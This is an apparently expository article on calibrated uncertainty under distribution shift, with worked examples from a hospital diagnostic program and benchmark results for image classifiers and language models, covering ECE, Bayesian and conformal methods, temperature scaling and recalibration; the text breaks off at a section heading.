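# Calibrated uncertainty under distribution shift, and the combination of Bayesian and conformal methods

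## Calibration, coverage and the kinds of distribution shift

Many predictive models report how certain their predictions are. A diagnostic program may give the probability of a disease, and a temperature forecast may give a range. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out true. The matching notion for ranges and lists of candidates is coverage, the probability that the reported set contains the true outcome. Bayesian statistics and conformal prediction both aim at these properties. Bayesian statistics starts from an explicit model of how the data arise, with prior probabilities for its unknown quantities, and derives every later probability from them. Conformal prediction accepts any model and uses labelled examples to work out how large a set of answers to report. Both run into difficulty when the cases met in use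 differ from those used to build the model, a change known as distribution shift.

Gammerman (2025) described a diagnostic program in *Machine Learning*, a 1996 lecture that he reissued with later remarks. The program was built on the records of 6,387 patients with abdominal pain at a hospital in Scotland. Each record held 135 yes-or-no symptoms and one of nine diagnoses, among them appendicitis, dyspepsia and perforated peptic ulcer. The program searched for informative combinations of symptoms, calculated what fraction of past patients with each combination had a given disease, and used that fraction as the probability for the next patient with the same combination.

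Suppose 80% of patients with one combination of symptoms in the Scottish records had appendicitis, and a second hospital installs the program. The 80% is still a correct summary of the Scottish records, but nothing in the program can show whether the same fraction holds at the second hospital. In the usual notation, the symptoms are the input X, the diagnosis is the label Y, and a joint distribution of X and Y describes which patients arrive and what they turn out to have. The distribution that produced the first hospital's records is the source distribution, and the one at the second hospital is the target distribution.

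### Measuring calibration

A classifier with several classes gives a predicted label Ŷ and a confidence P̂, the probability it attaches to that label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check this condition directly on a finite sample because, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, real predictions never share exactly the same confidence. The standard remedy is to sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. With n predictions in M bins, where bin Bₘ holds |Bₘ| of them, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

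ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

acc(Bₘ) is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence of all predictions in the bin. The table applies the formula to 200 imaginary patients, using three bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Patients | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Share of patients × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
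| 1/3 to 2/3 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| above 2/3 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.085. The classifier is underconfident in the lower two bins and overconfident in the top one, but these errors don't cancel because ECE uses absolute values. Over all 200 patients, the average confidence is 0.72 and the accuracy is 0.685, a difference of 0.035, so comparing only these averages would miss more than half of the error.

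ECE depends on the number of bins. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins; with ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.18. ECE also uses only the top class's probability, so it can't distinguish two classifiers with the same top class and probability, even if one puts the remainder on a harmless alternative and the other on a dangerous one. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a common variant for binary classification, which compares the share of positive cases in each bin with the average predicted probability of a positive.

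*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes the population version of the expected calibration error as ECE(θ; π), a function of the model's parameters θ and the distribution π that the cases come from. Calibration is therefore a property of the model and the distribution together, so the same model may have a different error at a different hospital.

### Calibrated and useless

A model can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. In Pavlovic's example, a data set holds seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and a model that answers "cat, 70%" to every picture has an ECE of zero. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, makes the same point with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One announces 50% each evening, while the other announces either 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Meteorologists call the long-run frequency climatology and treat a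 forecaster who only quotes it as having no skill. A common score in *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) is the percentage improvement over climatology.

One way to tell the two forecasters apart is to check calibration on a subset of days. Dawid lets an examiner choose the subset without looking at the outcomes, for example every odd day. If it rains on exactly those days, the forecaster who always announces 50% is badly wrong on them, while the crystal ball still passes. Similarly, a program calibrated over a whole hospital can be wrong in opposite directions for young and old patients.

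The other way is to replace ECE with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

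which is smallest at q = p. The forecaster of constant 50% scores 0.25 every day, and the crystal ball scores 0. As *Calibeating* (2022) explains, the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes remain among cases with the same forecast, and the whole difference between Dawid's two forecasters lies there.

Log loss, the other common rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that its expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true distribution of the label given the input. Log loss is infinite if the model gave the outcome a probability of zero, whereas the Brier score for a single yes-or-no event never exceeds 1, however confident the wrong forecast.

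### Probabilities from a Bayesian model

The counting program takes each fraction at face value. If only three past patients had a rare combination of symptoms and all three had appendicitis, the program's probability is 100%, which no doctor would accept. A Bayesian model treats the true frequency as an unknown parameter θ with a prior distribution. The data D turn the prior into a posterior distribution p(θ | D), and the prediction for a new patient averages over it:

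p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the simplest case. With a yes-or-no outcome and a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1, the probability that the next outcome is "yes" after r yeses in n trials is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After three yeses in three patients, this probability is 80% instead of 100%, and after 300 in 300 it is 99.7%.

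The same formula separates two sources of uncertainty that a single probability runs together. Take one symptom combination that the hospital has seen twice, once with appendicitis, and another that it has seen 1,000 times, 500 of them with appendicitis. The predictive probability is 50% for both. In the rare combination, though, θ itself is largely unknown (its posterior standard deviation is 0.22), while in the common one the data pin it down to within a percentage point or two. The variance of the outcome splits accordingly:

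Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

For the rare combination this is 0.25 = 0.20 + 0.05, and for the common one 0.25 = 0.24975 + 0.00025. The first term in each sum is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the outcome that would remain even if the doctors knew θ exactly. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as records accumulate.

What counts as noise depends on what the records contain. A blood test might separate the 500 patients with appendicitis from the 500 without, while another thousand records of the same 135 symptoms would not. Dawid concludes more generally in his 2014 survey that the right probability for an individual depends on the information taken into account, and changes as that information becomes more detailed. Neither term of the sum allows for misspecification, where the true process is not among those the model permits, because both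 terms are derived from the model.

### Credible sets, prediction sets and two meanings of 90%

Instead of a single diagnosis with a probability, a program can report a list. Suppose the posterior predictive distribution for a patient puts 62% on appendicitis, 21% on dyspepsia, 9% on a perforated ulcer and 8% on the other six diagnoses together. The first three add up to 92%, so they form a 90% credible set: a set that holds at least the stated share of the model's own probability. (Statisticians use the same term for sets of parameter values. Here it refers to outcomes.)

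A prediction set is any set of candidate outcomes for a new input, whatever method produced it. If C(X) is the set for input X, its coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X)), the probability that it contains the true outcome Y. A user who tolerates an error rate α asks for coverage of at least 1 − α, for instance 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) defines marginal coverage as this probability averaged over the new cases and over the calibration set. The calibration set consists of labelled examples that the method keeps out of training and uses to decide how large its prediction sets must be.

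Because marginal coverage is an average, coverage can differ greatly between groups. If four patients in five are under 65, sets that contain the true diagnosis for 96% of those patients and 66% of older patients have 90% marginal coverage. Coverage also doesn't measure usefulness. A program that lists all nine diagnoses for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest has exactly 90% coverage. Prediction sets therefore need to be judged by their size as well, much as calibrated forecasts need to be judged by their refinement.

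The 90% of a credible set is a different quantity from 90% coverage. A 90% credible set contains 90% of the model's probability for this patient, given these data, whether or not the model is any good. Coverage is how often the set contains the truth when the procedure is repeated with new data and a new patient each time. The two can differ in neural networks, whose final layer, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Angelopoulos and Bates call the softmax outputs a heuristic, because the network may have overfitted. Listing the top classes until the outputs reach 90% would be right if they were the true probabilities, but otherwise the lists may not contain the true class 90% of the time.

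The two meanings coincide when a parameter value is drawn from the prior and the data are generated from the model with that value. According to the documentation of Stan, a software package for Bayesian modelling, a 90% posterior interval then contains the drawn value with probability 90%, because that value is distributed like a draw from the posterior. This is often what people mean when they say that Bayesian inference is calibrated by construction. The argument applies to real data only if they arise in the same way, with parameter values drawn from the same prior.

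Dawid's 1982 theorem makes the inside view precise. It applies to a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. The test days can be chosen by any rule that uses only information available before each day. If the number of test days keeps growing without limit, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the difference between the average forecast and the actual frequency on those days will go to zero. Similarly, someone who issues 75% credible intervals for the next day's temperature must be certain that, in the long run, three quarters of them will contain the actual temperature.

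Dawid described this as a problem for the theory. If 80% of the temperatures turn out above the values that the forecaster gave a 50% chance of being exceeded, he must attribute this to chance to stay consistent with his own probabilities, however long the run. The theorem doesn't guarantee that his forecasts will match real outcomes. Under weak technical conditions, they do become calibrated if the model includes the true distribution, the prior leaves no parameter value out and the data can identify the parameter. Without these assumptions, there is no such guarantee. Oakes and Dawid each showed in 1985 that no forecasting system stays calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes.

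How much this should worry a Bayesian depends on how common the bad sequences are. Dawid replied that any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns them a total probability of zero. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) counters that they are typical by a topological measure of size, which does not depend on anyone's probabilities. Neither measure is a frequency that a hospital could observe, so neither shows how often real forecasts go wrong. The dispute does, however, rule out treating a model's certainty about its own calibration as evidence of calibration.

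### Where the two traditions come from

The study of calibration developed in weather forecasting. Brier published his score in 1950, and by the 1970s American meteorologists were routinely issuing probabilities of rain. Dawid's paper took its examples from Denver's weather and cited a study by Murphy and Winkler (1977), which found that experienced forecasters were generally well calibrated.

Conformal prediction began in the theory of random sequences. Vladimir Vovk studied in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, who wanted to know what makes a finite sequence look random. According to the history in Angelopoulos and Bates, the idea that one element can stand out from an otherwise typical sequence became the nonconformity score, which measures how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) turned this into a method for the support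 vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary determined by a few examples, the support vectors.

Their method adds the new case to the data with each of the two possible labels in turn. If the new case is a support vector under one label, and only a small fraction of the examples are support vectors, then that label would make the new case unusual, so the method predicts the other label with high confidence. The reasoning assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Later versions need only exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he, Vovk and Gammerman were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, the 2005 book that set out the theory.

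### Three kinds of shift

Neither tradition's assumptions say what happens when the program moves to the second hospital. That depends on which part of the joint distribution changes, and there are two ways to take it apart:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the distribution of the label given the input, p(y | x), stays fixed. For example, the second hospital might serve an older town. It would see more 70-year-olds, but a 70-year-old with given symptoms would have the same chance of appendicitis at either hospital.

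Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. For example, appendicitis causes the same symptoms at both hospitals but is rarer among the second hospital's patients. In a simple case with two classes, appendicitis and everything else, a symptom pattern occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of the others. If 30% of patients at the first hospital have appendicitis, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the pattern a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. If only 10% have it at the second, the probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. A program that was exactly right at the first hospital would still give 72% at the second.

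Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). The first hospital might have recorded the admitting doctor's diagnosis, while the second records appendicitis only after a surgeon has confirmed it. The same symptoms can then receive different labels, even if p(x) is unchanged. Label shift also alters p(y | x), but that change comes entirely from the new class frequencies and can be calculated from them. The term concept shift is most useful for changes that can't be calculated this way, where neither p(y | x) nor p(x | y) stays the same. A real move between hospitals can easily combine several shifts, such as an older population, a rarer disease and a stricter rule for recording it.

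## Why calibration degrades when inputs change

Calibration only requires scores to be right on average, so a calibrated score of 80% may be too low for some of the patients who receive it and too high for others, as long as the errors cancel. Whether they cancel depends on the mix of patients, so a change in that mix can spoil the calibration even if the disease and the program stay the same.

### The same score for a different mix

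Suppose the inputs that a classifier scores at 0.8 fall into two groups. The classifier is right on 90% of group A and 60% of group B. In the source data, two thirds of these inputs belong to A, so its overall accuracy at this score is

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8,

and it is calibrated. In the target data only one third belong to A, and the accuracy becomes

1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.7.

The classifier is now overconfident by ten percentage points, although its accuracy within each group is the same as before.

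To see when this happens in general, take a yes-or-no outcome Y. Let s(x) be the score for input x, η(x) the true probability that Y = 1 given x, and p and q the source and target distributions. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how much more common an input is in the target. Under covariate shift η is the same in both places, so the target frequency at a score v is a reweighted source average:

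P_q(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) = E_p[w(X) η(X) | s(X) = v] / E_p[w(X) | s(X) = v].

If the model is calibrated on the source, the plain average of η at this score is v. Subtracting v from both sides then gives the calibration error on the target:

P_q(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) − v = Cov_p(w(X), η(X) | s(X) = v) / E_p[w(X) | s(X) = v].

The covariance is taken over source inputs with score v. It is negative when inputs with a lower true probability become more common. In the example, Y = 1 means that the classifier is right. If the score 0.8 is equally frequent in the source and the target, w is 1/2 for group A and 2 for group B. The mean weight is then 1, the covariance is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.1, and the accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.7, as before.

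Calibration therefore survives a covariate shift if this covariance is zero at every score. For one particular shift that can happen by luck, for example if the target has twice as many inputs scored 0.8 but the same proportion of A among them. To survive every covariate shift, the model must give each input its true probability, s(x) = η(x), because then no variation in η remains among inputs with the same score. A classifier that could tell the groups apart and scored them 0.9 and 0.6 would pass. Ordinary calibration is much weaker than this, as the forecaster who always announces the climatological average shows. (Marginal coverage is also an average over inputs, so conformal prediction sets are exposed to the same problem.)

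Multicalibration lies between the two. It requires the errors to average out at each score under every weighting in a chosen class of functions, such as the indicators of many overlapping groups. The covariance above equals E_p[w(X)(η(X) − v) | s(X) = v], which is such a weighted average. A multicalibrated predictor therefore stays calibrated on a new target if the class can closely approximate the density ratio, as *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves. The method needs no data from the target, but the predictor's developers must choose the class before they know what the shift will be. In the example, a class that can't distinguish A from B gives no protection.

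### Confidence far from the training data

The density ratio is defined only for inputs that the source distribution can produce. For other inputs, good calibration on the source does not constrain the score, and many neural networks give high scores there.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced the behaviour to the network's ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits (the raw class scores before the softmax) are an affine function Vx + a, where V and a are specific to that region.

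Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. Beyond some value of t, the point tx stays within a single region for good. The lead of class k over class j is then

t (V_k − V_j) · x + (a_k − a_j).

Unless the logits of the leading classes grow at exactly the same rate, the top class's lead increases without limit and its softmax probability approaches one. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether tx resembles anything in the training data, so moving away from the boundary between the classes raises the probability of a class even where there are no examples of it.

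The theorem describes a limit that many real inputs can't approach. Because pixel values have a maximum, confidence on images can't become arbitrarily high in this way, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. Blurring a photograph also doesn't scale up its pixel values. The theorem shows that these networks have no built-in tendency to become less confident, but it doesn't predict how overconfident they will be on a given target.

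Hein and colleagues added such a tendency by training image classifiers to give low confidence far from the training data, which barely affected test error or confidence on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates those of the original classes far from the data. Both remedies work best when the input is obviously unlike the training data, but they don't determine how confident the model should be about a patient who is only a little older than those in the records.

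### When the labels change

Concept shift makes even a perfect model miscalibrated. Suppose a program gives every patient at the first hospital the exact probability that appendicitis will be recorded. The second hospital receives the same kinds of patients, but its surgeons confirm only nine in ten of the cases that the first hospital would have recorded. Of the patients scored at 80%, only 72% have appendicitis recorded at the second hospital.

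Writing η_p and η_q for the true probabilities at the two places, the error at score v splits into two parts:

Suppose a classifier gives input X a score s(X), its predicted probability that Y = 1. Let p be the training distribution and q the deployment distribution, and let η_p(x) and η_q(x) be the probabilities that Y = 1 given X = x under each. The calibration error at score v under q is then P_q(Y = 1 | s(X) = v) − v = (E_q[η_p(X) | s(X) = v] − v) + E_q[η_q(X) − η_p(X) | s(X) = v]. If the classifier is calibrated under p, the first term can be nonzero only when the mix of inputs that receive score v changes. The second term is the average change in the probability that Y = 1 for those inputs, and it is zero when only the input distribution changes.

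The term in parentheses is the error that would remain if labels followed the old rule. It includes the effect of a new mix of inputs and, where η_p is defined for inputs that the source never produced, the effect of poor extrapolation. The last term is the change in the labels themselves. It also includes label shift, which made the 72% in the earlier two-hospital example, exactly right at first, wrong when appendicitis was rarer. The two terms can have opposite signs and cancel, so a model may look calibrated on a target even though both errors are present. In the example of the stricter surgeons, the whole error comes from the last term, and the inputs look exactly as they did before.

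### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for an overconfident network is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found to be the simplest and often the most effective method for modern networks. It divides all logits z by one positive number T before the softmax:

p̂_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. With two classes whose logits differ by 3, T = 2 reduces the confidence from 95% to 82%. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out of training. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, accuracy stays the same, because dividing by T doesn't change which logit is largest.

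This can work very well if the network is too confident across the board and the held-out examples resemble the cases met in use, but it can't correct the errors described above. In the example with groups A and B, the score of 0.8 is already right on the source, so the source labels give no reason to change it. With target labels, one could choose T = 1.64, which lowers 0.8 to 0.7 when there are two classes. But the same temperature lowers 0.95 to 0.86, which is wrong if the mix among those inputs hasn't changed. A and B would also still share a score, so the next change of mix would spoil the calibration again.

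Temperature scaling divides the top class's logit lead by T, but the lead still grows as inputs move far from the training data. With T = 2, an input has to be about twice as far away to get the same confidence. Under concept shift, the held-out labels used to fit T follow the old relationship between inputs and labels, so T is fitted to the wrong frequencies.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of these methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) after applying 16 types of corruption to the images, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, using a data set published by the company Criteo, and simulated shift by replacing the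 values of categorical features, such as identifiers, with random ones.

The comparison included the plain softmax, temperature scaling and several methods that average over more than one set of parameters. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. Dropout runs the network many times, switching off random units each time, and averages the results. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) fits an approximate Bayesian posterior over the weights. The table gives the ECE over all the corrupted versions of each data set.

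| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median | Criteo, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensembles | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

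On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the median calibration error by more than half, but for a quarter of the corrupted test sets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 18 points or more. On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than no recalibration. The ranking of methods on clean data also poorly predicted their ranking under shift.

Ensembles did best on most measures and were also the most accurate on the images. Their better calibration comes from averaging networks that can disagree. If one network gives 99% to "cat" and another gives 99% to "dog", their average is about 50% for each. Separately trained networks tend to agree where they had data and differ where they had to extrapolate, so averaging lowers confidence mostly where it should be lower. Ovadia and colleagues found that size alone did not explain the improvement, since doubling the number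 of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong shift. Five members gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

SVI was the best method on shifted handwritten digits, but it was hard to train on larger problems and did badly on the advertising data. In a test with DNA sequences, classifiers trained to recognize ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. Even the best method was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

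The advantage of ensembles depends on their members disagreeing. Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, trained ensembles of 20 networks to outline organs in medical scans. They tested the ensembles on noisy, rotated and partly blacked-out scans, and on MRI scans after training on CT. The members were too similar to give reliable uncertainty estimates. A sampling method designed to visit several separate regions of the Bayesian posterior did better.

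### Satellite images in 2026

Most image systems now start from a foundation model, a network that developers pretrain on a very large data set so that others can adapt it to many tasks. This broad training might make new inputs less unfamiliar. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* on satellite and aerial images, using 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial imagery, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a simple baseline with random filters. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

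On clean images, the average ECE was about 0.036 and accuracy was 84%. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images per data set did not reduce the ECE. Scaling changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders trained on satellite and aerial imagery, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose encoders. Almost all of the classifiers became overconfident. No method can recover the right answer when thick cloud hides the ground, but a classifier would still be calibrated if its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

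Results on clean images also did not help to pick an encoder that would stay well calibrated under shift. The correlation between the encoders' ECE rankings on clean images and under the same level of cloud was 0.07. Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose encoder, had an ECE of only 0.09 under this cloud, but its calibration was average under motion blur.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried two other repairs. Ensembles of five linear classifiers improved calibration somewhat at the third level of cloud, but for one encoder they worsened it at the fifth. This doesn't contradict the stronger result in the 2019 benchmark, because the five classifiers shared an embedding and so could disagree less than the benchmark's complete networks. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a distribution over functions, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled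 it on clean images, to 0.108.

One fallback is to pass the least confident predictions to a human. On clean images, this improved the accuracy of the remaining predictions. The gain from removing the least confident 10% shrank to zero as the corruption became more severe, because so many of the wrong predictions were confident.

Under corruption, embeddings from satellite-trained encoders changed less than the others but lost just as much information about the label. This may explain the overconfidence, since a classifier's confidence tends to stay high when the embedding it receives hardly changes. The evidence is correlational, however, and Panopticon had a stable embedding but was the least overconfident encoder. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size. The corruptions were artificial and the encoders were not fine-tuned, so the exact figures may not carry over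 to other uses.

### Language models outside their tuning data

Language models have the same problem, but it is less visible because a harder or unfamiliar question doesn't look corrupted. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and then tested it on other question sets without further tuning.

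| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (tuning data) | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 6.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 18.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 72.1% | 25.4% |

If all of the ECE is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 99% on ARC-Easy and 97% on CommonsenseQA. Confidence would then have fallen by only two points between the two datasets, while accuracy fell by 21.

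Almost all of the 18.3% ECE on ARC-Challenge comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than from distribution shift. When Xie and colleagues tuned the same model on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE on that set was still 17.2%. The error on CommonsenseQA may have a similar origin. The ECE hardly rose on SciQ, which also shows that new questions do little harm to calibration if the model answers them as well as the old ones.

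The researchers traced much of the overconfidence to the later stages of tuning, when accuracy improves only slightly but the ECE rises. To counter this, they penalised the final model for moving too far from the predictions and features of an early version. This reduced the ECE on ARC-Challenge to 3.6% after tuning on that set, and to 9.3% after tuning on ARC-Easy. With much of the general overconfidence gone, the difference between these figures shows that the shift also worsens calibration.

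Difficulty also affects calibration in commercial models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern is an example of the mixture problem. A model can be calibrated over a mix of easy and hard questions because the two errors cancel, and then become overconfident when its users ask mostly hard ones.

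The format of a question can change a model's confidence in its answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six recent open models and found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, harms calibration. The chat format makes it worse. Models gave up to 26% higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. The answer is equally likely to be correct in both places, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong. Presenting the model's answer as user input reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

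Temperature scaling is only a partial remedy here too. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), it reduced overconfidence under shift in models tuned on human preferences, but their most confident answers were still right less often than the probabilities implied. The paper's own method, which changes the training, brought confidence closer to accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to give a confidence before and after reasoning through mathematics problems. On general-knowledge and science questions, these models were better calibrated than models trained to give a single confidence, though some errors remained. Competing methods sometimes distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better, despite their higher calibration error.

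### Recalibrating with unlabelled inputs

A hospital that installs a diagnostic program may have thousands of its own patient records long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. Several methods use these unlabelled records to adjust the program's probabilities, and each relies on an assumption in place of the missing diagnoses.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. If the source also covers all target inputs, the average of any loss ℓ over the target equals a weighted average over the source:

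E_q[ℓ(X, Y)] = E_p[w(X) ℓ(X, Y)].

The developer can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, an input that this classifier assigns to the target with probability d gets the weight d/(1 − d). The developer then fits the temperature on the weighted source examples. In the example with groups A and B, the weights of 1/2 and 2 would give the true accuracy of 0.7 without any target labels.

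In practice the weights can be very poor. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) tested two methods of this kind, CPCS and TransCal, on an ImageNet classifier applied to black-and-white sketches. The ECE was 22.3% with plain softmax and 16.1% with ordinary temperature scaling, but 38.8% with CPCS and 52.2% with TransCal. A classifier trained to tell photographs from sketches can do so almost perfectly, so nearly every photograph gets a weight close to zero, and the few that don't dominate the result. On another data set, where training had brought the source and target features closer together, TransCal had the lowest average error of all the methods tested. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), which replaces the calibration objective but keeps the assumption of covariate shift, reports lower errors on simulated and real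 shifts.

Salvador and colleagues proposed a method that avoids the weights. They pixelated their labelled calibration images at five intensities, which gave six sets including the original, and fitted a temperature to each. For a new target, they used the temperature of the set whose average confidence was closest to the target's. About 100 unlabelled images were enough for this comparison, and the ECE on the sketches fell to 10.7%. The method assumes that two data sets with the same average confidence need the same correction. This is doubtful for the satellite encoders of Lehmann and colleagues, because for some of them confidence did not fall as accuracy collapsed. The method would then pick a temperature meant for much cleaner images.

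Other methods estimate the error rate from how often models disagree. If two networks trained separately on the same data often give different answers on new inputs, at least one of them must often be wrong. Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed that the expected disagreement rate equals the expected error rate if the ensemble satisfies a sufficiently strong form of calibration. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the argument is circular. The expected disagreement is the error rate the ensemble predicts, so it matches the real error rate only if the ensemble is calibrated on the target. Checking that requires target labels. They also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, which is when a user would most want the estimate.

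*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a language model's confidence using agreement between answers instead of labels. On languages outside its calibration data, the method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities, but its formal guarantee does not hold under this shift. A variant that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data. When it was calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, it was less well calibrated than the raw probabilities, apparently because the relation between probability and agreement had changed.

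If only the class frequencies have changed, the old probabilities can be corrected exactly. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to estimate the class frequencies in the target, multiply each old class probability by the ratio of target to source frequency, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. In the earlier two-hospital example, 15% of all patients at the second hospital have the symptom pattern. The pattern occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of those without it, so the share π of patients with appendicitis there satisfies 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.15. This gives π = 10%, compared with 30% at the first hospital. The ratios are therefore 1/3 for appendicitis and 9/7 for everything else. For a patient with the pattern, they change the old probabilities of 72% and 28% to 0.24 and 0.36, and rescaling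 gives a 40% probability of appendicitis.

The calculation is right if appendicitis causes the same symptoms at both hospitals. But a covariate shift could also make the pattern rarer at the second hospital, 15% instead of 25%, without changing the chance of appendicitis given the symptoms. The correct probability would then be 72% instead of 40%, but the unlabelled records would be identical in both cases.

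## What a Bayesian posterior knows about unfamiliar inputs

Recalibration with unlabelled inputs requires a sample from the target distribution. Many researchers have hoped that Bayesian methods would not need one, because a Bayesian model should automatically become more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

A large modern network has far more weights than its training data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. These settings give similar predictions on the training data but may disagree elsewhere. The posterior predictive distribution averages over them, so its uncertainty grows wherever they disagree. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason Bayesian deep learning is a promising way to fix overconfidence. The argument also requires that some of the averaged settings give roughly correct predictions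 on the new inputs.

### Where the argument works

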